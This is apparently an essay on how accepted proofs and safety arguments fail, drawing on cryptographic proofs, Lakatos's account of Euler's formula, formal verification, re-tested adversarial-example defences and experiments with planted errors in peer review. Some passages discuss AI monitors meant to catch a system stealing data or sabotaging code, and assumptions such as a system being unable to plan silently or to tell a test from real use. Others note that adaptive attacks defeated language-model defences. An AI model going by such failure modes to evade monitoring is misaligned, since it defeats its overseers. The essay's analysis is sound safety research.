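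Definitions do improve. Rogaway recalls in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (2016) that in 1997 he and three colleagues defined shared-key encryption as secrecy alone and assumed that users could supply random numbers. Users expected encryption to expose tampering too, and they often supplied poor random numbers. Between 2000 and 2006, he and others developed a definition that covers tampering and needs only a counter instead of random numbers. The latest version of TLS, which protects web traffic, allows only encryption methods of this newer type.

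### The case for security proofs

Replying to an early article by Koblitz and Menezes, Goldreich called their position reactionary. He argues that cryptographers need rigour more than other engineers do. A bridge designer can plan for the usual weather, but an attacker deliberately creates conditions that the designer didn't expect. A list of known attacks is therefore no protection, and designers can justify assumptions only about the attacker's computing power. They also have to specify exactly what counts as a break, because attackers will exploit anything left vague.

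Goldreich argues that proving a scheme secure from an assumption is better than simply assuming the scheme is secure, because some assumptions are much easier to judge than others. For example, in a zero-knowledge proof, one person convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldreich knows of no intuitive reason to think this is possible for hard problems, and thinks most people would guess that it isn't. But there is a proof that it is possible if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which nearly everyone believes.

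When schemes with proofs fail, Goldreich blames bad definitions. That fits the lottery example well, but not OAEP or OCB2, where the reasoning was wrong. He accepts that researchers make such mistakes and takes them as a reason to be more careful.

Even a loose reduction can be useful, as Damgård explains in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the older RSA encryption standard by submitting his own ciphertexts and exploiting the error messages. His attack gave no way to solve the RSA problem itself. If the standard had had a reduction to that problem, however loose, any such shortcut would also have given a fast way to solve it. Damgård says that design errors usually create shortcuts of this kind. He concedes that a loose reduction doesn't help with choosing key sizes, which is where the designers of MQDSS went wrong.

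*In defense of Provable Security* (Green, 2013) emphasises that experts are scarce. There are many ways to encrypt long messages with AES, and without proofs analysts would have to study each one separately. If every method has a reduction to AES, analysts can concentrate on AES, although all the methods then depend on the same assumption. The cryptographer David Cash commented that, as far as he knew, whenever someone attacked a proven method of this kind, one could identify the assumption that the attack violated, though OCB2 later became an exception.

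Rogaway's answer to the problem of empty guarantees is to give explicit formulas. In 1994 he, Mihir Bellare and Joe Kilian analysed CBC-MAC, a way of using a block cipher to compute authentication tags. If an attacker sees tags for q messages of m blocks each, and a block has n bits, their chance of forging a tag exceeds the insecurity of the cipher itself by at most

2m²q² / 2^n

AES has 128-bit blocks, so a one-kilobyte message has 2^6 of them. For a billion messages, the formula gives 2 × 2^12 × 2^60 / 2^128, or 2^−55, which is negligible. The older cipher DES has 64-bit blocks, so the same messages have 2^7 blocks each, and the formula gives 2^11. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for DES here, and anyone can discover this by doing the arithmetic before relying on the theorem.

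Koblitz and Menezes write that they are not opposed to proofs, and that it would be wrong to reject them for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics. They also accept that when designers get stuck on a proof, the obstacle may reveal a weakness that an attacker could use. But they object to the "misleading hype", and want designers to drop the term "provable security" and keep relying on attempted attacks and sound engineering.

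Cryptographers still disagree about whether to design schemes so that they have proofs. Damgård thinks they should, because an ingredient added only to make the proof work may also block an attack nobody has thought of. Koblitz and Menezes reply that such ingredients can create weaknesses. Their example is the signature scheme that Bob exploited in the lottery. Its designers wanted a proof that avoided the random oracle model, and ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent don't have its weakness. They also note that a tight reduction is easy to give if all users share one elliptic curve, but nobody knows one if each user has a different curve. They think it would be foolish to conclude that sharing is safer. Neither side can settle this with examples, since an attack that an extra ingredient prevented usually leaves no record.

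### Have schemes with proofs fared better?

Goldreich claims in a footnote that schemes based on intuition have failed "way more often" than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis, but he gives no figures. Green, summarising a talk by Bernstein, gives some counterevidence. AES and the hash functions BLAKE and Keccak have no real security proofs, but analysts have made very little progress against them. Systems with proofs from the era of MD5, a hash function broken long ago, are equally broken because their designers chose keys and parameters badly.

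This comparison understates the value of proofs. AES and Keccak won public competitions in which analysts broke many of the rival designs, most of which also had no proofs. AES also does a different job from the schemes that have proofs. Much of cryptography relies on reductions that assume a cipher like AES is secure.

Comparing schemes that do the same job is fairer, but two pairs discussed earlier give opposite results. The older RSA encryption standard had no proof, and Bleichenbacher broke it. Its successor, OAEP, had a faulty proof but turned out to be secure with RSA. In key agreement, HMQV had a serious weakness that its predecessor MQV did not, even though only HMQV had a proof.

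A larger sample would still be hard to interpret. The leading conferences have expected proofs since about the late 1990s, so recent schemes without proofs probably come more often from people outside the research community. If these schemes fail more often, their designers' inexperience could be the reason. A proof may also discourage other people from studying a scheme, as Koblitz and Menezes warn, and its flaws would then take longer to find. And researchers would have to decide what counts as a failure. MQDSS fell far short of its claimed security, but the attack on it still takes 2^95 steps, which is beyond any real attacker.

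Competitions offer a better test, because all the entries do the same job and face the same analysts over the same period. Rogaway describes CAESAR, an authenticated encryption competition that attracted 57 submissions. Researchers could count how many entries analysts broke before it ended, separating those with proofs from those without. Even if fewer entries with proofs were broken, the reason might be that the teams that wrote good proofs were also better designers.

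## How mathematical proofs are revised

Mathematicians rarely face an attacker, but they publish faulty proofs too, and philosophers have studied how they respond to counterexamples. The best-known study, Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), is a dialogue in which a teacher and some pupils try to prove a formula about solid shapes. The pupils make arguments that nineteenth-century mathematicians had used, and the footnotes give the actual history.

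### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only F has changed, so we now need to show that V − E + F = 1.
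2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a corner, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

For a cube, the total is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1 after step 1 and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1 after step 2.

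A pupil objects to step 3. If we take a triangle from the middle of the network, we lose a face but no edges or corners, and the total falls to 0. The teacher replies that we should take triangles only from the boundary. The pupil then finds an order in which the eighth removal from the cube's network takes away two edges and no corner, and leaves two separate triangles. The teacher can then claim only that some suitable order exists.

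Lakatos calls an example that refutes a step of the proof a local counterexample, and one that refutes the conclusion a global counterexample. The pupil's examples are only local, because the formula is still true of the cube. They show that the proof is faulty but not that the theorem is false.

### Two shapes that break the formula

Simon Lhuilier published two global counterexamples in 1813. One is a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it. Each cube contributes 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so

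16 − 24 + 12 = 4

Lhuilier got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, in which some of the clear crystals had other crystals inside them.

The other is a picture frame made of four bars that meet in diagonal joints. Each joint has four corners and four edges, and each bar has four long edges and four faces. The frame therefore has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and

16 − 32 + 16 = 0

Step 1 fails for both shapes because neither will stretch flat after we cut out a face. The hollow cube has two surfaces, and one of them is still closed. The frame has a hole through the middle.

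Now suppose the frame has no visible joints, so that its front and back are each a single ring-shaped face. It then has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The ring-shaped faces violate step 2, because a line from a ring's outer edge to its inner edge doesn't divide it in two. The formula still holds, but only because the hole lowers the total by two and each of the two rings raises it by one. Anyone who tested the formula on this frame would have counted the result as a success.

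### Four ways to respond

The simplest response is surrender, which means giving up the formula. This discards a result that is true of every cube, prism and pyramid, and does not explain why the formula failed.

Monster-barring keeps the theorem's wording but changes the meaning of a word in it. One of Lakatos's pupils insists that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and this is two. Another pupil then joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which makes a single surface with V − E + F = 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. The first pupil responds by requiring that exactly two faces meet at each edge. As late as 1890, Ernest de Jonquières ruled out the picture frame with a condition about how planes cut through its hole. Defining a polyhedron as a shape for which V − E + F = 2, as Richard Baltzer in effect suggested in 1860, would rule out every counterexample, but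 we would then learn nothing from the theorem.

In exception-barring, we accept that the counterexamples are polyhedra and restate the theorem to exclude them. Restricting the formula to polyhedra without hollows or holes is not enough. A cube with a smaller cube stuck to one face, which Aberdein (2019), in *Mathematical Monsters*, calls the crested cube, has neither, yet 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 rather than 2. We could restrict the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents, but that would exclude many dented shapes that obey it. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, agrees with Lakatos that both kinds of barring are weak because they ignore the proof, so nobody knows whether the formula is true of the remaining shapes.

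In lemma incorporation, we find the step of the proof that the counterexample violates and make it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube and the picture frame violate step 1, so we claim the formula only for polyhedra that stretch flat once we remove a face. The crested cube violates step 2 because it has a ring-shaped face, so we also require that every diagonal divide its face in two. The new theorem covers fewer shapes, but it shows where the formula applies and why. Cryptographers similarly repaired the proof for RSA-OAEP by adding a stronger assumption.

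### How a faulty proof survives known counterexamples

Lhuilier's counterexamples appeared within about two years of Cauchy's proof, in a journal whose editor said that he already knew of them, but other mathematicians overlooked them. The hollow cube was rediscovered in 1832, and Aberdein notes that works published in 1827 and 1858 still missed the picture frame. De Jonquières, who knew about Lhuilier's shapes, wrote in 1890 that Cauchy's proof should have removed all doubt in 1811. People found the counterexamples to Euler's formula almost at once but needed most of a century to take account of them, whereas the delay with OAEP and OCB2 was in finding the error.

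An error in a proof can last for years beside known counterexamples, perhaps because people often reason with "schematic proofs", as Bundy, Jamnik and Fugard suggest in *What is a proof?* (2005). A schematic proof is a procedure that should produce a proof for any case we give it. We learn Cauchy's procedure by trying it on a cube and perhaps a pyramid. It works, so we trust it for every polyhedron without proving that it always works. This would also explain how people could prove something about polyhedra before anyone had defined the word properly, since they needed only examples. The procedure fails on a hollow cube but still works on every ordinary shape, so it is tempting to treat the cube as the problem rather than the procedure.

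Bundy and colleagues offer this as a possible model of how people think, and the history of one theorem can't confirm it. But informal safety arguments can persuade people in the same way. A reader who follows how a monitor would catch an AI system stealing data, and then sabotaging code, may come to believe that the monitor would catch anything.

### Proof as a social process

Mathematics is reliable even though individual readers are easy to convince. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a proof increases confidence only after the mathematical community has worked on it. Other mathematicians discuss, teach and simplify the proof and use the theorem in their own work, which tends to expose errors. Most theorems never get this treatment. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, quotes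 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's remark that "only a tiny fraction come to be understood and believed" by any sizeable group of mathematicians.

*Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that a mathematician gains confidence in a proof by rereading it, more from the approval of friends, and most from the approval of the learned world. Martin and Pease also studied discussions on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians ask one another questions. In their sample, 37% of the discussions acknowledged an error, but 90% of the questions got at least a partial answer.

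De Millo and colleagues used this account to attack program verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification. They argued that such proofs are so long and dull that nobody discusses or teaches them, and that programs keep changing. They also objected to the specification itself. The 1977 version of their paper opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser about how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matches a vague intuition of it. Dai makes the same objection about formal definitions of "harm".

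Their argument looks weaker now that computers can check every step of a long, dull proof that no one wants to read. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accept that proving is a social activity but see no conflict with formal checking. But Rosser's question still stands, because a computer can't check whether a specification describes what people wanted.

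The social process sometimes fails to settle whether a proof is right. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein and Ashton, 2023) mentions Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture as a recent example. The process also depends on how people use a result. Many cryptographers built on OCB2 without needing to follow its proof. A safety argument for a new architecture may get even less use. People write it to get a decision, and once they have one, nobody has much reason to work through the argument again.

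### Does Lakatos's account apply more widely?

Lakatos drew his general lessons from very few cases. Besides Euler's formula, his main example was a theorem of Cauchy's, which said that the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions is continuous. The functions x, x², x³ and so on are a counterexample. They are all continuous, but from 0 to 1 they converge to a function that is 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it is 1. Mathematicians corrected the theorem by requiring "uniform" convergence, in which the functions approach the limit at every point together.

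Critics have questioned how typical such cases are. Mary Leng has challenged Lakatos's account of how mathematics develops, and one objection is that counterexamples drove older mathematics but not that of the twentieth century. Brendan Larvor, however, points out that Lakatos said in his doctoral thesis that the account didn't cover all of mathematics. Aberdein adds that Lakatos took some liberties with the historical record, even in the footnotes.

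Werndl tested his account of definitions on a modern subject, the mathematics of random-looking behaviour in physical systems. Lakatos had stressed definitions that people adopt because a proof needs them, such as uniform convergence. Werndl found three other grounds for accepting a definition:

- It captures an informal idea that is useful for describing the natural world.
- It is equivalent, in a natural way, to some condition that mathematicians already value.
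- It removes a redundant condition from a definition that people already accept.

She thinks that all of these can be reasonable, and that the same definition can have different justifications in different arguments.

The justification for a definition matters a great deal in safety arguments. A mathematician who can't prove a theorem about all polyhedra can harmlessly settle for one about a smaller class. But a developer who defines "harm" in whatever way makes a proof work may end up with a theorem that has nothing to do with the harms people were worried about. The definition of harm needs the first of Werndl's justifications, even if another definition would be more convenient.

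### How "secure encryption" changed its meaning

Cryptographers have revised the meaning of "secure" several times. Rogaway recalls in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) that before 1982 the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. That year, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined message privacy to mean, roughly, that an attacker learns nothing useful about a message from its ciphertext. Under this definition, public-key encryption has to be randomized. Otherwise, an attacker who suspects a message is "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext.

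Later definitions also gave the attacker access to decryptions of other ciphertexts. Theorists had described such attackers by about 1990, several years before Bleichenbacher used this kind of access to break the older RSA standard.

Rogaway says that another gap lasted until 2000 because nobody noticed that there was anything to define. Engineers knew that users wanted both secrecy and protection against tampering. Each had its own definition, so people assumed that they could simply do both. But the combination can leak information even when each part meets its definition. Suppose the sender encrypts a message and attaches an authentication tag calculated from the unencrypted message. The tag has to be hard to forge, but it doesn't have to hide anything. Repeated messages may therefore have identical tags, which would let an eavesdropper tell when somebody sends the same message twice.

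After the combined definition appeared, the US National Security Agency released a scheme intended to achieve both goals efficiently. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and three other researchers also broke it quickly. Rogaway credits the definition, which made clear exactly what an attack had to achieve. In his experience, the first person to define a complicated goal can usually break all the existing protocols for it easily.

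This counts against Dai's view that formalising an argument does little to fix its weaknesses. Even if nobody can prove that a definition of harm is right, writing it down might quickly expose bad safety arguments. But Rogaway was hardly neutral, since he designed competing schemes, and his definition didn't keep his own scheme, OCB2, from being broken.

First attempts at definitions often contain mistakes too. Rogaway and Bellare published a definition of security for protocols that give two parties a shared key. It let the attacker test a key only as the last action. Charles Rackoff then showed by example that a protocol could meet this definition and still be unsafe for some applications that use the key, so Rogaway and Bellare removed the restriction. They also changed their minds twice about how to decide which two participants were partners in a conversation. Rogaway concludes that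 definitions emerge, change and are abandoned more than people think.

When an attack succeeds despite a proof, cryptographers can say that the attack is outside the model, much as mathematicians responded to the hollow cube. This is often true. In 1999 Larry Paulson proved the security of the basic protocol behind TLS, and researchers have broken TLS about once a year since. Some of the attacks used extensions that didn't exist when he wrote, and others exploited details of the encryption that he had deliberately left out. His proof may well be correct, and people in his field now tend to call such work "modelling" rather than "proving". But an attack outside the model still harms the users whose messages it exposes. Cryptography improved when researchers expanded the model to include the new attacks.

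### Why communities learn slowly

Some security engineers think research communities learn slowly from failed proofs because of their culture. They cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares human thinking to a jazz musician who may improvise alone but draws on a tradition that other people built. A shared tradition helps researchers work on a problem together, but it also makes some questions seem irrelevant. If a community's proofs normally describe protocols that run correctly, its members may pay little attention to what happens after an error. The attacks on SSH and on the older RSA standard both exploited error handling.

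These engineers think the problem is worse when a failure crosses the boundary between two communities. Banks protected secret keys with the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device whose hardware had the US government's highest security rating. In the early 2000s, Mike Bond and Jolyon Clulow showed that attackers could defeat it through the commands its software accepted. IBM already knew about one of the attacks and had dealt with it by asking users, in a footnote to the manual, not to do it. The researchers gave IBM ten months' warning before publishing, but IBM's software and hardware teams spent the time arguing about whose fault it was.

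A more recent example involves invisible characters that change the order in which text appears on a screen, so that a person reads something different from what a computer processes. Researchers found that these characters could disguise malicious source code and also mislead language models. By 2022 the maintainers of programming tools had mostly fixed the problem, but the developers of language models mostly hadn't. The engineers attribute this to the maintainers being used to issuing security patches, unlike the model developers.

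This account relies on a few stories, mostly told by participants, and ordinary incentives could explain the IBM case just as well. If the account is right, errors should last longer when fixing them requires two communities to cooperate, which someone could check. Fixing errors in safety arguments for new AI architectures usually requires such cooperation, because these arguments combine claims about machine learning, computer security and human oversight.

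### What formal checking has found

Until recently, nobody could say much about how many errors remained in proofs that mathematicians had accepted. To formalise a proof, people or AI systems rewrite it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that this is laborious because proofs written for people skip steps that seem obvious, and a Lean proof must include them.

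The largest test so far concerns the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In 24 days, staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. They also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. Even if each was in a different article, they would affect at most about 7% of the articles.

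The most serious problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem itself is true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it in a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. In Lakatos's terms, these were local counterexamples, like the triangle in the middle of the network, and it took 40 years to find them.

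In a smaller study with similar results, Castillo-Ramirez (2026, *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of interest. It flagged a mistake in five of them, including one of his own papers, and he confirmed all five. He says mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public, so knowledge of them survives only as folklore. This serves newcomers poorly, as well as anyone in another field who wants to use the results.

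A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that a critic had found a counterexample to a lemma in one of the mathematician's papers. The section's main theorem still held. But the paper had also misdescribed a key definition on which all the later results depended, and neither the critic nor, apparently, the referee had noticed. The definition is the part of the argument that corresponds to the modelling claim.

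The evidence from formalisation is more reassuring than the evidence from cryptography. None of the 34 problems invalidated the classification, whereas at least four of the ten cryptographic theorems whose proofs Nandi faulted were false. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because people formalise theorems they already believe. Mathematicians had also spent decades using the classification, which is the kind of testing De Millo and colleagues had in mind. *Accepted proofs (2023)* describes some accepted proofs that people could repair because the overall plan was robust, and others that turned out to be fundamentally wrong.

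A successful formalisation doesn't necessarily show that the original proof was right. An AI system that gets stuck on a bad step can find a different argument that the computer will accept. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that there is such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. The Lean version doesn't correspond to the written one. This hardly matters for the mathematics, as long as the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. But anyone who uses formalisation to estimate how often written proofs are faulty could miss errors that the AI system worked around.

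### When the first counterexample could be a disaster

The teacher in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* can safely welcome counterexamples, because a hollow cube that refutes a theorem about polyhedra does no damage. If the claim is that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe, a global counterexample, which refutes the claim itself, is a catastrophe. Developers therefore need to find local counterexamples first, which refute individual steps in the argument.

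It is often possible to find a fault in one step of an argument without a counterexample to its conclusion. The pupil who removed the middle triangle found a fault in Cauchy's proof by using an ordinary cube. Suppose a developer argues that a monitor will catch dangerous plans because the system can't make complicated plans without writing its reasoning down. A small, harmless model that solved many-step problems without writing anything down would be a counterexample to that step, so nobody would need to build a dangerous system to find the fault.

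The developer might reply that the small model was unusual or the test contrived. That could be true, but it could also be monster-barring. One way to tell is to ask the developer to add the difference to the argument as a condition and show that the real system meets it. If the developer can't say which step the difference affects, the exclusion is no better than de Jonquières's rule about planes.

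Even a properly incorporated condition may not help much if it is hard to check. We can check whether a given polyhedron will stretch flat. But in "the monitor works, provided that the system can't plan silently", the condition may be no easier to establish than the original claim that the monitor works. The revised argument would then be correct, but it wouldn't show that the monitor works. Researchers who revised debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, have faced this problem too.

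Local counterexamples also have to exist in systems that are safe to study. Some assumptions, such as that a system can't tell a test from real use, may hold for every weak system and fail only for a very capable one. No experiment on small models would expose such a failure in advance. A developer could look for a design whose safety doesn't depend on that assumption, or delay using the system where a failure would be catastrophic.

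## Experiments with re-tested defences and planted errors

Experiments can show more directly than a list of well-known failures how often accepted arguments are wrong. Researchers can choose a set of published defences and try to break every one, or hide errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers find.

### Defences for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "school bus", to a picture. In 2013 researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and others soon proposed defences. The inventors of a defence usually test it rather than prove that it works. They attack their own system and report how often it still gives the right label.

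In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the system but offered no mathematical proof. The attacks stayed within each paper's own limits on how much an attacker could change a picture, so nobody could dismiss a successful attack for exceeding them. Six defences failed completely and a seventh failed partly. The table shows how often four of the defences still gave the right label under attack.

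| Defence | Inventors' test | Re-test | Why the inventors expected it to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding the pixels and training on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% | An attack they had designed for it did no better |
| Transforming the picture first | Over 60% | 0% | They thought attackers would need to know its random choices |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% | They thought a stronger attack was impossible to compute |
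| Cleaning the picture with a second network | 46% | 9% | They thought an attack on the whole system was too hard to compute |

Athalye and colleagues concluded that all seven defences had interfered with the standard search for adversarial examples without removing the examples. The defences' inventors had searched, found few examples, and inferred that few existed.

In the paper on recoding pixels, accuracy stayed at 80% when the inventors attacked the system with full knowledge of it, but fell to 67% under an attack that used no knowledge of the system's internals. An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so knowing more should never make an attack weaker. The test with full knowledge must therefore have been a poor one, and a careful reviewer could have worked this out from the published figures.

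Both surviving defences had been tested properly by their inventors. One, which trained the model on adversarial examples, still gave the right label 47% of the time. The other's inventors had claimed only 16% accuracy.

The re-test appeared in February 2018, before the conference met, whereas errors in well-known security proofs typically lasted for years. Attacking a classifier is probably quicker than rereading a proof, but it must also have helped that Athalye and colleagues set out to break the defences.

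Almost no new defences in 2017 came with an adaptive test, in which the inventors design an attack for that defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether these tests had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, taking only one when two relied on the same idea. They reported the result for every defence on their original list.

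All thirteen defences did much worse when re-tested than their inventors had claimed, and most gave no real protection. Twelve of the thirteen teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

The inventors already had the necessary knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. Many inventors had reused an attack that beat some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had measured an attack's progress by a quantity that didn't track success. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that inventors made these mistakes partly because earlier papers on broken defences described the attack that worked but not how anyone had found it.

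Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but they chose the papers for variety rather than at random, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. They also took care not to call the underlying ideas worthless. Their result does show that an inventor's failure to break their own system is weak evidence that it is secure, even when peer reviewers have accepted that evidence. In 2025 and 2026, researchers who adapted their attacks to a particular language-model defence usually got past it too. A defence that fails against a deliberate attacker may still reduce ordinary accidents.

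### Certificates that ignore rounding

Some inventors offer a proof, called a robustness certificate, that no change below a stated size can alter the label a classifier gives a particular picture. Most of these proofs treat the classifier's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a classifier changes its label when a total passes 101. If we start from 100 and add 0.4 three times, the exact total is 101.2. The computer rounds 100.4 back to 100 each time, so its total stays at 100. A correct proof about the exact total would therefore predict the wrong label. Real computers keep many more digits, so the errors are tiny, but a certificate is supposed to have no exceptions.

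*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes inputs that changed the label even though they lay within the certified distance. Several certification methods had this fault. The paper also proposes fixing it by calculating how large the rounding errors could be and allowing for them.

Four years later, most certifiers still assumed exact arithmetic, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Rounding affects both the classifier's calculations and the certifier's, and the paper gives a check that allows for both. In the experiments, the corrected check certified nearly as many images as before on all but one of the datasets.

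This is a clear case of model mismatch, and it is unusually easy to repair. But a repaired certificate covers only small changes of one kind, and users may care about other kinds.

### What human reviewers miss

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight errors to a medical paper and sent it to established reviewers. No reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

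Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2008 with reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three clinical trial reports that had already passed review. There were 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 of them read each report and found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter found one major error or none.

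Clinical trials are a favourable case for reviewers, because medical researchers have had a standard checklist for reporting them since 1996. Reviewers of a safety argument for a new architecture have nothing comparable. Training reviewers doesn't seem to be an easy solution, since experiments with ways of improving peer review have had mixed results.

In another experiment, 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the results of an invented manuscript didn't support its conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

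Adding reviewers should catch more errors. If each had an independent 30% chance of finding a given error, three reviewers would all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), and ten would 3% of the time. But some errors are harder to find than others, so the real improvement is smaller.

Mathematicians don't always agree on what counts as an error. In 2013 Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos, Keith Weber and Lara Alcock asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They were divided, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds when the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised. The mathematicians had different standards, so more careful reading wouldn't have settled the disagreement. A panel judging a safety argument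 could easily split in the same way, and a developer would then be tempted to decide by majority vote.

### What AI reviewers miss

AI systems now find many planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, and the weakest system, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. The individual scores matter less than the overall pattern because newer models have come out since.

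The combined score is lower than it looks. Litvak ranked eleven set-ups. If they had missed errors independently, we could multiply their miss rates to get the chance that all of them missed a given error:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

At that rate, the systems together would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors, but they missed seven. Running the same model three times also found no additional errors.

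The seven errors the systems missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. This weakness is worrying for using AI systems to check safety arguments, because the attacks on SSH also exploited omissions.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got similar results with papers from eight subject areas. Their best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% when it read the whole paper at once, but 71.6% when it read it passage by passage and kept a running summary of definitions and claims.

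Neither experiment measured false alarms, which matter because somebody has to check every comment. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers. Some presumably concerned real flaws in the original papers, but nobody knows how many. Nguyen and colleagues also studied a public version of their system. Users liked its comments somewhat more often than they disliked them, and their most common complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

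*To Err Is Human* examined 316 of its system's complaints about published AI papers and confirmed 263, so about one in six was wrong. The paper also planted 90 errors in other papers, and the system found 60% of them.

#### Judging whole proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models as judges of whole proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview, accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected only 17 valid ones. The smaller model would be a much worse judge of safety arguments, because accepting unsound ones causes most of the harm, as the earlier example with Bayes' rule showed.

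Other tests have found the opposite bias. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the most common mistake for every model was rejecting a valid proof. One older model, DeepSeek-V3, did so in all 247 cases. Detection rates therefore mean little without false-alarm rates, because a checker that rejects everything will also catch every flaw.

Checking a proof step by step seems to reduce both missed flaws and false objections. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test with 10 flawed research proofs and 11 valid ones. Ordinary AI judges missed the planted flaws and complained about gaps that didn't exist. A system that confirmed each step separately caught all 10 flawed proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. With only 10 flawed proofs, though, a checker that misses a quarter of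 all flaws would still catch every one about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

One of the three valid proofs that the system didn't pass divided by certain numbers that its stated conditions allowed to be zero. Experts in that field assume these numbers aren't zero, so they considered the proof valid, but the system's objection was correct for the proof as written. Krawczyk's proof for HMQV had relied on a similar unstated condition, and in that case the omission mattered.

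In ordinary research use, one AI system may find errors that others have repeatedly missed. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory paper that three strong AI systems had reviewed over twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify then found one, although it ran on an older model than at least one of the other systems. In OSVerify, one AI agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them. It also found mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints that OpenAI had released. Liu, who works with the people who built OSVerify, chose these examples, so they don't show how often it succeeds. Still, counting the twelve clean reviews as twelve independent checks would have led to far too much confidence in the number theory paper.

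#### Errors in the statement

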